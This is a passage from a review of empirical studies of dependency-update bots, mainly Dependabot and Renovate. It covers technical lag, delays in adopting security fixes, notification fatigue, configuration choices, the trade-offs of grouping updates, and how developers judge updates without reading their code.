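- **First dependency:** she uses a version released on 1 March, and the latest came out on 30 April. The lag is 60 days.
- **Second dependency:** she already has the latest version, so the lag is zero.
- **Third dependency:** she uses version 0.9.8, released on 20 May. The latest version, 1.0.0, came out earlier, on 10 May, because the package's developers went on fixing the old series. The difference is −10 days, which the formula replaces with zero.

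Vera's technical lag is (60 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 20 days. The measure compares two release dates and ignores how long she has had to update. Her first dependency was already 60 days behind on 1 May, the day after the new release, and is still 60 days behind in July. Updating a rarely released package by one version can therefore remove a lot of lag at once.

The researchers calculated the lag of 613 npm projects every 15 days, from 90 days before each one adopted Dependabot to 90 days after. The mean lag fell from 48.99 days at adoption to 25.38 days at the end. The number of projects with no lag rose from 159 to 219 over the same period, which is more than a third of the projects.

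Lag might have been falling anyway, so the researchers used regression discontinuity. They fitted one straight line to the measurements before adoption and another to those after it, then measured the gap between the lines on the adoption date. The slope of the first line captures any existing trend, and the gap shows what changed when the bot arrived. Lag fell by 31 days at that point, from roughly 60 to 29, which is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001).

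The main objection to crediting Dependabot with the drop in lag is that many projects were already improving before they adopted it. Mean lag fell by about 25 days, from 73.68, in the 90 days before adoption, and by about 24 days afterwards. Lag was already shrinking in 216 of the projects. The medians are stronger evidence for Dependabot, falling from 16.27 days to 13.96 before adoption and then to 3.62 afterwards. Lag also fell after adoption in 220 of the 303 projects where it had been growing.

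Regression discontinuity accounts for a steady trend, but it can't separate the effect of the bot from the effect of deciding to install it. Someone who writes a dependabot.yml may well update every package in the same week, which would also show up as a sudden fall in lag on the adoption date. He and colleagues had no comparison group of projects that updated their packages in this way without a bot. They also left out projects that dropped Dependabot within 90 days, where it had presumably helped least. The bot probably does reduce lag, since the typical project's lag changed little until the bot arrived, but some of the 31 days may be due to the people who installed it.

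### How long vulnerable versions stay in use

The longest delay in this research is a mean of 512 days, which Rebatchi and colleagues reported for vulnerable dependencies in projects that received Dependabot's security updates. This is the time from the day the vulnerable version entered the project to the day Dependabot opened its pull request, so it does not include the time developers took to respond to the pull request. For much of that period there was no fix to install, because the fix was published a mean of 362 days after the vulnerable version entered the project.

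A better measure for this purpose is the time between a fixed release becoming available and the project adopting it, by whatever route. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, measured this delay for Java packages in the Maven registry. They found 1,677 cases where a project had adopted a fixed release, and checked which Dependabot features the project was using at the time.

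| Dependabot use at adoption of the fix | Cases | Median delay in days | More than 90 days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 993 | 110.6 | 52.9% |
| Security updates | 542 | 73.2 | 46.9% |
| Version updates | 142 | 10.4 | 31.0% |

Hasan and colleagues suggest that timing explains why ordinary version updates were associated with faster security fixes than security updates were. Dependabot can open a security update only after someone has published the vulnerability, but it can open a version update as soon as the new release appears. For about 82% of the vulnerabilities the researchers could date, the fixed release came out before the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. A project that accepts routine updates can therefore be protected from a vulnerability before its developers know about it.

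The records of individual updates fit this explanation. In the two most common sequences of events, a pull request or issue appeared a median of 105 and 57.5 days after the vulnerability became public, and the project then adopted the fix on the same day or within about a week. Most of the delay came before the pull request or issue was opened. Only 12 of the 171 pull requests and issues that the researchers read mentioned the vulnerability.

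This association may not be causal, because people who configure version updates may be quicker with every kind of maintenance. Those people account for only 8.5% of the cases. The researchers also inferred that a project used security updates if it had Dependabot requests but no dependabot.yml, so some of those projects may have used the older Dependabot Preview. They could date the adoption of a fix in only 1,677 of the 44,450 cases where a project depended on a vulnerable package, so the table leaves out projects that never adopted one.

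In the Maven data, Hasan and colleagues found no linked pull request or issue for 41.7% of the adoptions, which a study of bot requests can therefore miss. Among the 171 they read, the fixes that bots proposed reached the project a median of 9 days after release, compared with 89 days for those that developers proposed. Anyone who looks only at bot requests sees mainly the fastest updates and will overestimate how quickly projects adopt fixes.

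Even with version updates turned on, nearly a third of the fixes arrived more than 90 days late. The researchers read 31 cases where a pull request or issue proposed the update before the vulnerability became public, but the project adopted it only afterwards. Dependabot had opened nine of these proposals, which stayed open because nobody merged them.

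## Do developers respond less as bot requests pile up?

The studies that compare projects with few and many bot requests have not found that projects with many merge a smaller share of them. Developers do complain about the number of requests, and many requests stay open because nobody looks at them. A common explanation is that developers who get too many stop looking, which Mirhosseini and Parnin's 2017 paper called notification fatigue. Later studies of dependency bots often cite that paper.

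### Complaints about volume

Mirhosseini and Parnin surveyed 62 developers, 55 of them recruited through programming forums and contacts at large companies and seven from projects that had closed Greenkeeper pull requests. Respondents expected to ignore another source of notifications or find it annoying, and one complained of "too many darn notifications". Others objected more to the pressure to respond than to the number of notifications. One said that such tools give less experienced engineers a false sense of urgency, so they keep responding to new releases instead of building anything.

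This is weak evidence for an idea that many later papers cite. Only seven respondents came from the bot's known users, and many of the others described what they expected to happen. The respondents' three main concerns were breaking changes, understanding what an update would do, and the work of adapting their code. Mirhosseini and Parnin linked the complaints to their finding that developers merged only a third of Greenkeeper's requests, but they didn't check whether projects with more requests merged a smaller share.

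In *Don't Disturb Me*, Wessel, Wiese and colleagues (2021) describe in more detail how volume could lead to neglect. They interviewed 21 people, 18 of them maintainers, about bots that act on pull requests. Some were dependency bots, while others reported test coverage, welcomed newcomers or closed inactive requests. Noise was the most common problem, raised by 12 people. Eight complained about how often or when bots acted, eight about several bots in one repository, and seven about the resulting information overload.

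In their account, a bot becomes noisy when it acts too often, writes too much or does things nobody asked for. Notifications pile up, and developers lose track of conversations and work. One interviewee missed important comments from colleagues among the bots' messages. Another had seen 30 bots comment in the same project. A third said that dependency bots can take over a project's CI, so people have to wait for their own changes to be tested.

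The interviewees disagreed about what counts as noise. One said the same message can be noise to one person and information to another, depending on their role in the project. Another found bots noisy only when they malfunctioned. Wessel and colleagues looked for interviewees by searching for people who had posted about bots and writing to projects that used at least three, so they probably heard from people with stronger views or more bots than usual. They didn't measure whether anyone merged fewer requests because of the noise.

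In a survey by He and colleagues, 31% of the 131 respondents agreed that Dependabot often opens more pull requests than they can handle, 47% disagreed and 22% were neutral. Two said it depends on how many dependencies a project has and how quickly those change. Respondents had a median of 410 recorded interactions with Dependabot, and 89% still used it for version updates, so the survey may underrepresent people who had given up on the bot. Among the 27 Dependabot removals that developers explained, fatigue was the most common reason, cited in nine.

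### Greenkeeper's false alarms

Besides pull requests, Greenkeeper opened GitHub issues when a new release of a dependency fell within the version range a project's manifest accepted but failed the project's CI. These issues mattered because anyone who installed the project could already be getting the faulty release. In *There's no Such Thing as a Free Lunch*, Rombaut, Cogo and colleagues (2023) studied 93,196 of these issues in 9,632 projects.

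From its first report on a project onward, Greenkeeper opened about half of the project's issues, but the mean was only about ten reports per project in four years of data. Whenever another version of the reported package came out, Greenkeeper tested it and posted the result as a comment, which led to another notification. Bots posted 354,901 comments on these reports, nearly four per report, while people posted 10,724.

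Many of the reports were false alarms. About a fifth of the human comments indicated that the new release had not caused the CI failure. Greenkeeper's tests suggest that the problem was more common. After opening a report, the bot often restored the old version and reran the tests. This should have returned the project to its previous state, but the tests still failed more than two-thirds of the time. When Rombaut and colleagues examined such cases by hand, they often found causes unrelated to the update, such as a badly configured CI environment.

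False alarms, like high volume, could lead developers to ignore a bot's warnings. A developer who learns that the warnings are usually wrong has good reason to ignore the next one, even if only ten arrive in four years. In that case, sending fewer warnings would help only if they were also more accurate.

However, developers did not neglect Greenkeeper's reports more than other issues. Projects closed 82.3% of them, compared with 79.8% of their other issues. A closed report might mean that someone fixed the problem or dismissed it, and other bots may have closed some automatically. Of the reports that stayed open, 99% had no comment or linked commit from a developer. Similarly, developers tend to either merge bot pull requests quickly or leave them alone.

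### Merge rates in busier projects

Alfadel and colleagues found some statistical support for fatigue when they modelled which security updates developers had merged within four days. Projects with more dependencies were slower (coefficient −0.23, p = 0.005). An increase of one standard deviation in the number of dependencies multiplies the odds of a fast merge (the chance of a fast merge divided by the chance of a slow one) by e^−0.23, or 0.79. Across the whole dataset, 77% of merges were fast, and an increase of that size would lower the figure to about 73%.

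Alfadel and colleagues suggest that projects with many dependencies receive an overwhelming number of security updates, which developers take longer to get through. Their model also includes the number of security updates each project had already received, which tests this idea more directly. That number had no significant effect on speed (coefficient 0.03, p = 0.617). The number of dependencies may instead reflect how complicated a project is and how much checking an update needs.

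This isn't strong evidence against fatigue, though. The median project had received only six security updates, and the busiest 48. The count leaves out ordinary version updates, which the older Dependabot Preview also sent. The model covers only merged requests, so it excludes the ones that developers ignored. The model also includes the percentage of earlier security updates that the project had merged, which was the best predictor of a fast merge. If high volume had made developers accept fewer updates, the resulting slowdown could have appeared in the model as an effect of their low acceptance rate rather than of volume.

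Mohayeji and colleagues divided 978 projects into four groups by the number of security updates they received in a year. The table below shows the average merge rate in each group and what happened to the vulnerabilities that prompted the requests.

| Security updates in the year | Mean merge rate | Vulnerabilities that Dependabot's commits fixed | Vulnerabilities that developers fixed by hand | Vulnerabilities that nobody fixed |
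|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 49% | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| 3–4 | 59% | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| 5–10 | 57% | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| 11–67 | 61% | 60% | 24% | 16% |

The table gives no sign that volume wears developers down, since merge rates do not fall as the number of updates rises. The lowest average is in the group with one or two updates, and none of the differences between the groups is statistically significant (adjusted p ≥ 0.15).

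Some other results fit the idea of fatigue. The share of vulnerabilities that nobody fixed rises from 9% in projects with three or four updates to 16% in the busiest group. Mohayeji and colleagues suggest that notifications may have overwhelmed developers. But the projects with the fewest updates left the largest share unfixed, at 24%. The increase in the busiest group also comes entirely from a drop in manual fixes, from 35% to 24%, while Dependabot's share grew slightly. Developers in busy projects seem to have kept merging the bot's requests but done less of the extra work by hand.

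The results over time are similarly mixed. Developers fixed about 75% of the vulnerabilities from the first four months within 60 days, compared with about 50% and 60% of those from the next two four-month periods. This could mean that developers were getting tired, or that the later vulnerabilities were harder to fix. But in projects that received security updates throughout the year, the average merge rate stayed about the same.

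The main weakness of this comparison is that even the busiest projects received few requests. A project needed only 11 security updates in a year, less than one a month, to join the top group, and the maximum of 67 is little more than one a week. The median project in He and colleagues' sample received at least two Dependabot requests a week, and developers across the sample still merged 70% of version updates. However, that sample left out projects that had merged fewer than ten requests. Fatigue may begin at a volume that Mohayeji and colleagues' projects never reached, but developers on some projects seem to cope with such volumes.

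### Why the effect of volume remains unknown

Projects that receive many bot requests differ from quieter ones in ways that also affect how developers respond. They have more dependencies, and they may also have more maintainers or merge some updates automatically. In Alfadel and colleagues' model, recent activity and auto-merge predicted fast merges more strongly than the number of dependencies did. A large, active team could tire of bot requests and still handle them faster than a single volunteer who receives five a year.

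The way developers respond can also change the volume. By default, Dependabot keeps no more than five version updates open at a time, so a project that merges them promptly will receive requests for more packages than one that ignores them. Neglect can therefore keep the count low, which makes developers with more requests look more attentive. Some of the most overwhelmed projects will also have removed the bot and dropped out of the comparison.

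The merge rate is a poor measure of attention. When packages publish more often, Dependabot replaces more of its requests before anyone sees them, so the merge rate can fall as volume rises even if developers check as regularly as before. A better measure would be how long the newest request waits before a person acts on it, including requests that nobody ever acts on.

An experiment could separate the effect of volume from these other differences. Researchers could take projects that already use Dependabot and randomly set a low or high limit on ordinary version updates each month. Security updates would continue as usual, and the researchers would compare how long those updates waited in months with few other requests and in months with many. Combining several updates into one pull request would be a less useful test, because it would also change what developers have to review.

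Existing records could provide an easier test. Maintainers don't control when other people publish releases, and releases of several packages sometimes fall on the same day. Researchers could check whether an unrelated request waits longer in a busy week than in a quiet week in the same project. The dataset from He and colleagues seems large enough, with 540,665 requests for 167,841 different version changes. The same change often reached several projects, so researchers could also account for some updates being harder to accept than others. None of the studies discussed here made this comparison.

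### Security updates and severity

In He and colleagues' survey, 73% of respondents said they give higher priority to requests that update a vulnerable dependency. The projects' records only partly support this. Developers merged security updates slightly more often than version updates, but took longer on average. The mean time to merge was 1.76 days for version updates, compared with 3.45 days for security updates in projects with a dependabot.yml file and 8.15 days in projects without one.

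A minority of very slow merges probably explains much of this gap. In projects with a dependabot.yml, the median merge time was about four hours for both security and version updates. He et al. report a large statistical difference in merge times between the two, which is hard to reconcile with the equal medians.

The researchers suggest that developers were slower because they considered some vulnerabilities irrelevant. One respondent wanted Dependabot to ignore vulnerabilities in development tools that are not part of the finished product. Extra work is a less likely explanation, since 56% of respondents disagreed that security updates take more effort to review and merge.

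The slow merges could also come from the way Dependabot replaces its requests. If nobody merges a version update for a month, Dependabot will often replace it with an update to a newer release. A security update is more likely to stay open, and a developer may still merge it. These late merges raise both the merge rate and the average time to merge, so security updates could be merged more often and more slowly even if developers treated both kinds the same way.

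Developers who are short of time might also fix the most dangerous vulnerabilities first. GitHub rates each vulnerability as low, moderate, high or critical. Alfadel and colleagues found no significant link between severity and whether developers merged an update within four days (p = 0.683). Mohayeji and colleagues, however, found that projects fixed severe vulnerabilities sooner. Low-severity vulnerabilities were 2.3 times as likely to remain unfixed after a year as critical ones, and 1.7 times as likely as high-severity ones. All differences between levels were significant except the one between low and moderate.

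Both results could be right, because the studies measured different things. Alfadel and colleagues looked only at merged requests, and developers had merged about two-thirds of those within a day, so severity could make little difference. Mohayeji and colleagues also counted vulnerabilities that developers fixed by hand months later or never fixed. Severity may determine which of the remaining problems developers come back to, even if it doesn't affect the requests they merge straight away.

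Mohayeji and colleagues' result is therefore more useful for judging whether developers apply urgent fixes. They did not adjust it for other differences between vulnerabilities, so developers may have favoured critical ones because they were easier to fix. They also did not test whether developers still favour severe vulnerabilities when they receive many more requests.

### Low-value updates

Many requests make little difference to the software's users. In He et al.'s data, the five packages that Dependabot updated most often were all mainly development tools, and they accounted for about 14% of its requests. Delaying an update to such a tool is less likely to affect users than delaying an update to a package that runs in the finished product.

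Some requests update packages that the project doesn't use. Soto-Valero, Durieux and Baudry looked for such packages in the history of 435 Java projects in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Bloated Java Dependencies* (2021). They used DepClean, a tool that analyzes compiled code to find which dependencies it calls, directly or through other packages. DepClean reports a dependency as bloated if nothing calls it, so the project should still build without it.

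In the 143 projects that had used Dependabot, developers accepted 3,168 of the bot's updates to direct dependencies. Of these, 716 (22.6%) were for unused packages. Developers made another 12,062 updates themselves, of which 2,659 (22.0%) were for unused packages. The two shares are almost identical, so developers don't seem to check whether they need a package before updating it, with or without Dependabot.

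The study counted only the updates developers accepted, so it can't show whether they were more likely to ignore requests for unused packages. DepClean can also miss packages that a program loads only while it is running, so some of the "unused" packages may have been necessary. Even so, a bot that left out unused packages could save developers substantial work. It would both reduce the number of requests and raise the share worth reading, so if developers then responded faster, it would be hard to tell which change had helped.

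Removing an unused dependency also stops the requests to update it. Soto-Valero and colleagues found that this is usually safe, because 89.2% of the direct dependencies that were unused from the start or became unused later stayed unused. Most had never been used, and the researchers suspect that developers often copy manifests from other projects or add packages in advance. However, requests to remove a dependency can sit unmerged just as updates do. Developers of one plugin for the automation server Jenkins added a package and never used it. Someone opened a pull request to remove it 16 months later, but nobody had merged it by the time the paper was written.

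Some developers refuse updates because they don't need the package. Mohayeji and colleagues found 213 cases where developers explained their response to a vulnerability, and 39 of those cases involved unused dependencies. In another 20, developers expressed dissatisfaction with the bot. In five of these 20 cases, they had marked its requests as spam, and in 11 they had deleted the project's lockfiles to prevent further alerts. Deleting a lockfile removes the record of installed versions that Dependabot checks, but it doesn't itself fix the vulnerability.

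## What do developers do to cut the number of requests?

Developers can reduce the number of requests by editing the bot's configuration file. They can make the bot check for releases less often, limit how many requests are open at once, exclude some packages, or combine several updates in one request. Dependabot could not yet combine updates when He and colleagues collected their data. Of the 1,823 projects they studied, 776 had changed at least one of the other three settings, and 206 had dropped Dependabot.

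### Checking less often

Every dependabot.yml has to specify how often Dependabot checks for new versions. GitHub's reference lists intervals from every weekday to once a year, and its starter template uses weekly.

Checking less often reduces requests only for packages with more than one release between checks. If one of Vera's dependencies has a new release every week, weekly checks produce about four requests a month, while monthly checks produce one, for the newest version. A package released once a year produces one request a year either way. Monthly checks also delay updates. If releases are spread evenly, a new version waits about 15 days on average before a check finds it.

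Mend's hosted version of Renovate runs continuously, so requests can arrive at any hour. According to Renovate's *Noise Reduction* guide, many people restrict the bot to nights and weekends. Users can also give one set of packages its own schedule, such as monthly updates for eslint.

A narrow schedule can make merging slower. Two updates often change the same lockfile, so merging one creates a conflict in the other. Renovate then has to rebase the second request (rebuild it on the project's latest code), but it does so only when the schedule allows. A developer who sets aside Monday morning for ten updates may be able to merge only a few.

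### Caps, ignore lists and Renovate's dashboard

Developers can raise or lower Dependabot's default cap of five open version updates, but they can't change its separate limit of ten for security updates. Renovate by default allows up to ten open requests and two new ones an hour, according to Mend. It had no default limits until the commit *feat(config)!: non-zero defaults for PR concurrent, hourly limits* added them, and users can still turn them off.

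A cap limits how many requests are open at once, but it doesn't reduce the number of updates waiting. It also applies regardless of which updates matter. If the cap is five and Vera leaves five requests open because she doesn't want them, Dependabot won't open a sixth that she would have merged at once.

Developers can reduce the number of requests with an ignore list, which excludes a package by name, a range of its versions, or a type of update, such as all major versions. However, they may forget an entry and miss later releases they would have wanted.

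Renovate also has a dependency dashboard, a GitHub issue that lists the project's updates in one place and is on by default. Developers can set a rule that requires their approval on the dashboard before the bot opens a request. The dashboard is close to the single panel that one respondent to He and colleagues' survey wanted.

Renovate's presets, which are ready-made sets of rules, can raise the number of requests as well as lower it. The maintainers recommend config:best-practices, which, among other things, refreshes lockfiles every week and pins development tools to exact versions. A project that accepts a range of versions can receive a small release without a change to its manifest, but one that names an exact version needs an edit for each new release.

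### What projects changed

He et al. studied 3,921 Dependabot configurations from 1,588 projects, with a separate configuration for each package manager. Dependabot checked for updates daily in 56% of them and monthly in 7%. The limit on open pull requests was above the default of five in 36% and below it in 2%. About 87% let Dependabot update every dependency, while 10% had an ignore list and 1% allowed only certain packages.

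But the history of these files shows that developers in 336 projects lengthened the interval at some point, and lengthening was more common than shortening. Developers lowered the cap in 62.5% of the changes they made to it more than 90 days after adoption. He et al. concluded that developers start out wanting frequent updates and later feel overwhelmed.

The direction of these changes is weaker evidence than it seems. Daily is the shortest interval, so projects that start there can only lengthen it. Many projects also began with a high cap, which left more room to lower it than to raise it. Few caps are now below five, so most reductions probably ended at or above the default.

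The reasons developers gave are more convincing. One project switched to monthly checks to reduce noise, another limited Dependabot to one open request at a time, and a third added packages to its ignore list "to stop noise". But some developers ignored packages for other reasons, such as to avoid a breaking change or stay compatible with older software.

In the survey, half of the respondents said they had configured Dependabot to be less noisy, and a third said they had not. Most (56%) agreed that they could configure it to fit their project, and 22% disagreed. One respondent thought that people who complain about noise "just don't configure things correctly". But in interviews by Wessel and colleagues, most people who described such countermeasures saw them as a way to manage noise rather than avoid it.

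Developers also seem to prefer simple settings. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all projects that kept a cooldown set one general delay, and fewer than 10% used separate delays for major, minor or patch releases. A setting that needs a rule for each package may therefore help fewer projects than one that needs a single line.

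### Why developers wanted grouped updates

Grouping was the feature that developers requested most often in He and colleagues' survey, named by 29 of the 84 respondents whose wishes the researchers could classify. Developers wanted the bot to combine updates to packages that share a version number and are published together, such as the parts of the JavaScript tool babel, because one release leads to a burst of requests. They also wanted it to put "safe" updates in one request and leave risky ones separate for closer review.

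Some packages must be updated together, so their updates work only when grouped into one request. GitHub's *Grouped version updates for Dependabot are generally available* (2023) acknowledges that before grouping, separate requests for these packages "would always fail" until a developer made the update by hand.

GitHub released grouping for Dependabot as a public beta in June 2023 and made it generally available that August (GitHub, 2023). Renovate already had this feature. A Dependabot group can cover packages whose names match a pattern, packages used only in development, or updates of a certain type, such as patches. Updates that match no group still arrive as separate pull requests.

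Dependabot's grouping feature at first covered only version updates within one package ecosystem, such as npm. GitHub later extended it to security updates (*Dependabot grouped security updates generally available*, 2024) and then let one request cover several ecosystems, such as Docker and Python packages (*Single pull request for Dependabot (multi-ecosystem support)*, 2025). Since February 2026, a project with many directories can also receive one request for a package that all of them use, instead of one for each directory.

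Renovate's standard presets group packages that come from the same source repository, such as the parts of the web framework Angular, and developers can add their own groups. Tanna gives the example of a program that uses nine Amazon cloud services, each with its own package. Without grouping, the program would get nine requests whenever Amazon updates them all.

Grouping reduces CI runs even more than it reduces requests. Suppose five open requests all change the same lockfile. Each needs a CI run when it opens. After a developer merges the first, Dependabot has to rebase the other four, and their tests run again. If this happens after every merge, the five updates take 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 runs, compared with one for a group. The waiting can also be tedious, as a developer with three open requests for Python packages told He and colleagues that merging one meant waiting 15 minutes for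 the bot to resolve the conflicts.

### One failure in a group of ten

The main drawback of grouping is that one bad update can hold up all the others. Suppose each update has a 5% chance of failing CI, and that these failures are independent. If p is the chance that one update fails and n is the number in the group, the chance that the whole group passes is:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

About four in ten groups fail. In 31.5% of groups, exactly one update fails and delays the nine good ones, and in another 8.6%, two or more fail. With separate requests, Vera could merge all the good updates, which average 9.5 out of ten. With groups, she can merge only about six on average at the first attempt, and the other 3.5 have to wait.

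The table shows how quickly the chance of passing falls as groups grow. The 24% column uses the failure rate of Greenkeeper requests in Mirhosseini and Parnin's study.

| Updates in the group | Group passes if 1% fail alone | Group passes if 5% fail alone | Group passes if 24% fail alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 76% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 25% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 6% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 0.4% |

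Failures are unlikely to be independent, though. A badly configured CI service will fail every request, and Greenkeeper's many false alarms suggest that such shared causes may be common. When a fault unrelated to the updates causes the failures, the ten updates tend to fail together, so grouping them does little extra harm.

Even if a group of ten updates fails only when at least one would fail alone, a 5% failure rate per update means the group could pass anywhere from 50% to 95% of the time. The low end assumes that no two updates ever fail together, and the high end that all ten always do. The 60% figure is near the bottom of this range, so it probably overstates the harm of grouping.

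Packages that depend on each other are an exception to that rule, because their updates can fail tests separately but pass together. Two updates can also pass separately but conflict once both are in the project. Separate requests would only delay this problem until the developer had merged the first update and the tests for the second ran again.

When a group of updates fails CI, a developer has to find the cause. They can test half of the updates, then half of the remaining suspects, and so on, which takes up to four rounds for ten updates if only one is at fault. They may need to do the same search if the group passes CI but the software breaks later. Reverting the merge would remove all ten updates, including any that the project now relies on.

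According to GitHub's *A faster way to manage version updates with Dependabot* (2023), grouping updates reduces the risk of breaking changes, but Renovate's developers warn that it makes a failed build more likely and that "sometimes you're better off getting a single PR per dependency". Grouping does reduce the risk when packages have to change together. Their warning applies to unrelated packages grouped only for convenience, and to grouped security updates, where one failure can delay fixes for several vulnerabilities.

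We found no study of how grouping affects merge rates or breakage. Such a study would have to count updates instead of requests. If developers merge nine of ten separate requests, the merge rate is 90%, but if the same ten updates are grouped into one request, the rate is either 0% or 100%. A project could therefore adopt fewer updates after it starts grouping them and still have a higher merge rate.

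### How GCToolkit changed its settings

GitHub shows how the settings work together using the example of GCToolkit, the Microsoft library in which about one commit in six was a Dependabot update. The project checked for updates daily, didn't group them, and capped open requests at ten. In 2026 it switched to monthly checks and put all its GitHub Actions updates in one group. It also turned on monthly version updates for its Java packages, in a separate group.

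With the new settings, the project should receive one request a month for each of the two ecosystems, or about 24 a year, plus any security updates. It merged 61 updates for GitHub Actions alone in the year before July 2026. GitHub published the example soon after the change, so it doesn't yet show how well the settings worked.

GCToolkit's groups include major versions, which are the most likely to break something. In May 2026, a reviewer raised the same problem about a similar rule in another project's pull request, *ci: group Dependabot PRs* (2026). The reviewer approved the change but suggested that if major updates caused trouble, the project could limit the group to minor and patch updates or ignore major ones. With the first option, a major update arrives in its own request and can fail without delaying the rest.

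GitHub argues that a monthly schedule is safe because security updates bypass it, but this holds only if the project has turned security updates on. The argument also leaves out vulnerabilities that aren't public yet. Hasan and colleagues found that a fixed release is often available before a vulnerability becomes public, but until then a project can get it only through an ordinary version update, which a monthly schedule delays. For a stable library with few urgent updates, having fewer requests may still be worth the delay.

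### Summaries and sorted queues

Another approach is to make the requests easier to read without reducing their number. In *Bots for Pull Requests*, Wessel, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) showed 32 people with experience of bots a short film about an overwhelmed maintainer and asked them to invent a solution. Participants imagined a mediator bot that would summarise what the other bots had written and decide when to pass it on. One developer in *Guidelines for Developing Bots for GitHub* (Wessel, Zaidman and colleagues, 2022) wanted to hear about a new request only after its tests had passed and the other bots had finished commenting.

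*Together or Apart?* (Ribeiro, Nascimento and colleagues, 2022) presents such a mediator, FunnelBot, which combines the comments that several bots would post on a pull request into one comment with expandable categories. The researchers tested it with 25 students who were new to the project. Each student examined one pull request with FunnelBot and another with separate comments, in an order that varied between two groups.

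After trying both FunnelBot and separate comments, 77% of students in one group and 67% in the other said they found information faster with FunnelBot. The researchers did not report how long the students took, so this is only an impression. When the students had seen just one version, the two groups gave similar answers to most questions, but a quarter of FunnelBot users found some of the information unnecessary, compared with none of those who saw separate comments.

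FunnelBot combines comments within a pull request but doesn't reduce the number of requests, so it would do little to help a maintainer with 40 open dependency updates. *Triaging Dependabot With a Copilot Canvas* (Powell, 2026) describes a more recent tool that works on the whole queue. This add-on for GitHub's Copilot app arranges Dependabot requests by package, directory, ecosystem or status, and shows each request's type of version change and whether CI passed.

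Powell built the tool while helping to maintain a repository with many packages. GitHub's list of pull requests did not make it obvious which ones fixed vulnerabilities, or which changed the same lockfile and would conflict after the first merge, so Powell had been working this out across several browser tabs. The tool could save that effort without the risk of grouping updates, because each update is still tested separately. However, the developer still has to merge the requests and wait for the conflicts to clear.

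### Projects that dropped Dependabot

He and colleagues found 235 projects that no longer had a dependabot.yml. They excluded 29 where the file had disappeared because of a reorganisation or because work on the project had stopped. The other 206, or 11.3% of the sample, had dropped version updates. Only 27 had recorded why, and some gave several reasons.

| Reason for dropping Dependabot | Projects |
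|---|---|
| Notification fatigue | 9 |
| No grouped updates | 7 |
| Problems with the project's package manager | 7 |
| Too few configuration options | 5 |
| No auto-merge | 3 |
| Too many CI runs | 3 |
| Faults in Dependabot | 2 |
| Poor support for branches | 1 |
| Could not edit the project's own file formats | 1 |

Several of these reasons are also about volume. Without grouping, updates to related packages arrive in a burst of requests. The maintainers who complained about CI did so because Dependabot kept rebasing its requests and using up their CI allowance. One called this "a waste of money and carbon".

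Most of the projects kept using automation. In 141 cases, they switched to another bot or wrote their own automated workflow, and in 122 of those they chose Renovate. Survey respondents who had left Dependabot said Renovate had features they needed, such as grouping. He and colleagues did not check whether the projects received fewer requests afterwards. With its default settings, Renovate also opens many requests, and its developers write that new users often find it overwhelming within days or weeks.

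The 11.3% figure is a poor estimate of how many projects drop Dependabot today. Organisations sometimes remove it from many repositories at once, and one of them, octokit, accounted for 26 of the 206 removals. The sample also required at least ten merged requests, so it left out projects that gave up almost immediately. GitHub has since added grouping, and Dependabot now supports the package managers behind the seven compatibility complaints. Developers who left for those reasons might now stay, but nobody has repeated the count.

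### When GitHub pauses the bot

If developers neither answer Dependabot's requests nor turn it off, GitHub eventually pauses it. GitHub had introduced this for some repositories by March 2023 and later extended it to enterprise customers. According to GitHub, Dependabot pauses when all of the following have been true for at least 90 days:

- Nobody has merged or closed a Dependabot request.
- Nobody has changed the Dependabot configuration or given the bot a command in a comment.
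- Dependabot has been on for the whole period, opened at least one request before it began, and still has one open at the end.

The rule depends only on how people interact with the bot, although GitHub describes the affected repositories as inactive. A team that commits code every day but never touches a Dependabot request can meet all the conditions. So can a developer who uses the requests as reminders and updates packages by hand, because Dependabot closes the obsolete requests itself. If at least one request stays open, the bot may stop sending the reminders this developer relies on.

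The pause can cover security updates as well as version updates. Dependabot adds a notice and a label to its open requests, and the repository's settings page shows a banner. The bot starts again when a developer merges or closes one of its requests or edits the configuration file. Vulnerability alerts continue during the pause, but developers no longer receive pull requests with fixes.

GitHub has also reduced Dependabot's work on neglected requests. The bot stops rebasing a request left unmerged for 30 days, and it stops scheduled version checks after 30 failed runs until someone restarts them. These limits save CI time, and pausing the checks keeps ignored requests from piling up. The limits also make later merge rates harder to compare with earlier ones, since a project that ignores the bot now adds fewer unmerged requests to the total.

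GitHub announced in *Dependabot alerts will pause on inactive repositories* (2026) that from 8 December 2026 it will also turn off alerts on most repositories that have had no activity for a year. This rule does depend on activity in the project itself, and any new push turns the alerts back on. GitHub says the number of alerts is growing quickly and that it wants to keep Dependabot fast for repositories where people are still working.

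## How do developers judge an update without reading its code?

Better settings reduce the number of pull requests, but developers still have to decide what to do with each one they get. Developers who don't read an update's code can rely mainly on their own tests, other projects' test results, the release notes and the version number.

### Who reads the new code

None of the studies discussed here observed developers while they reviewed an update. Researchers know how long requests stayed open and what developers say they do, but not whether anyone read the release. The median time to merge a version update was four hours in the study by He and colleagues. In that time, a developer could have read a small release, or left the request unopened for hours and then merged it in seconds.

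The most direct evidence is *Trusting code in the wild* (Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024), a survey of contributors to the most downloaded packages for the Rust programming language and the packages these depend on. Of the 1,995 people contacted, 285 replied. Only 24% said they always or often review the changes in a package before they add or update it. In the comments, 44 described skimming the changes, for example in a changelog, 29 said that reviewing everything was too hard, and 28 said they look harder at a package when they first add it than when they update it.

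For updates alone, the true figure is probably below 24%, because the question also covered new packages. The respondents contribute to widely used packages, so they have more reason than most developers to be careful. People also tend to overstate how often they follow a recommended practice.

Some developers judge the people behind a package instead of its code. In a survey by Hamer and colleagues, 51% of respondents said that the reputation of a change's authors and reviewers always or often affects how carefully they check it, but only 29% said they regularly look at who those people are. They may also not recognise many of the names. The survey showed each respondent ten Rust contributors, and in 1,375 cases records indicated that the two had worked together. In 41% of those cases, the respondent had never heard of the contributor. Many of these pairs had only edited the same file within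 30 days of each other. Where one had reviewed the other's code, the respondent had never heard of the contributor in 12% of cases.

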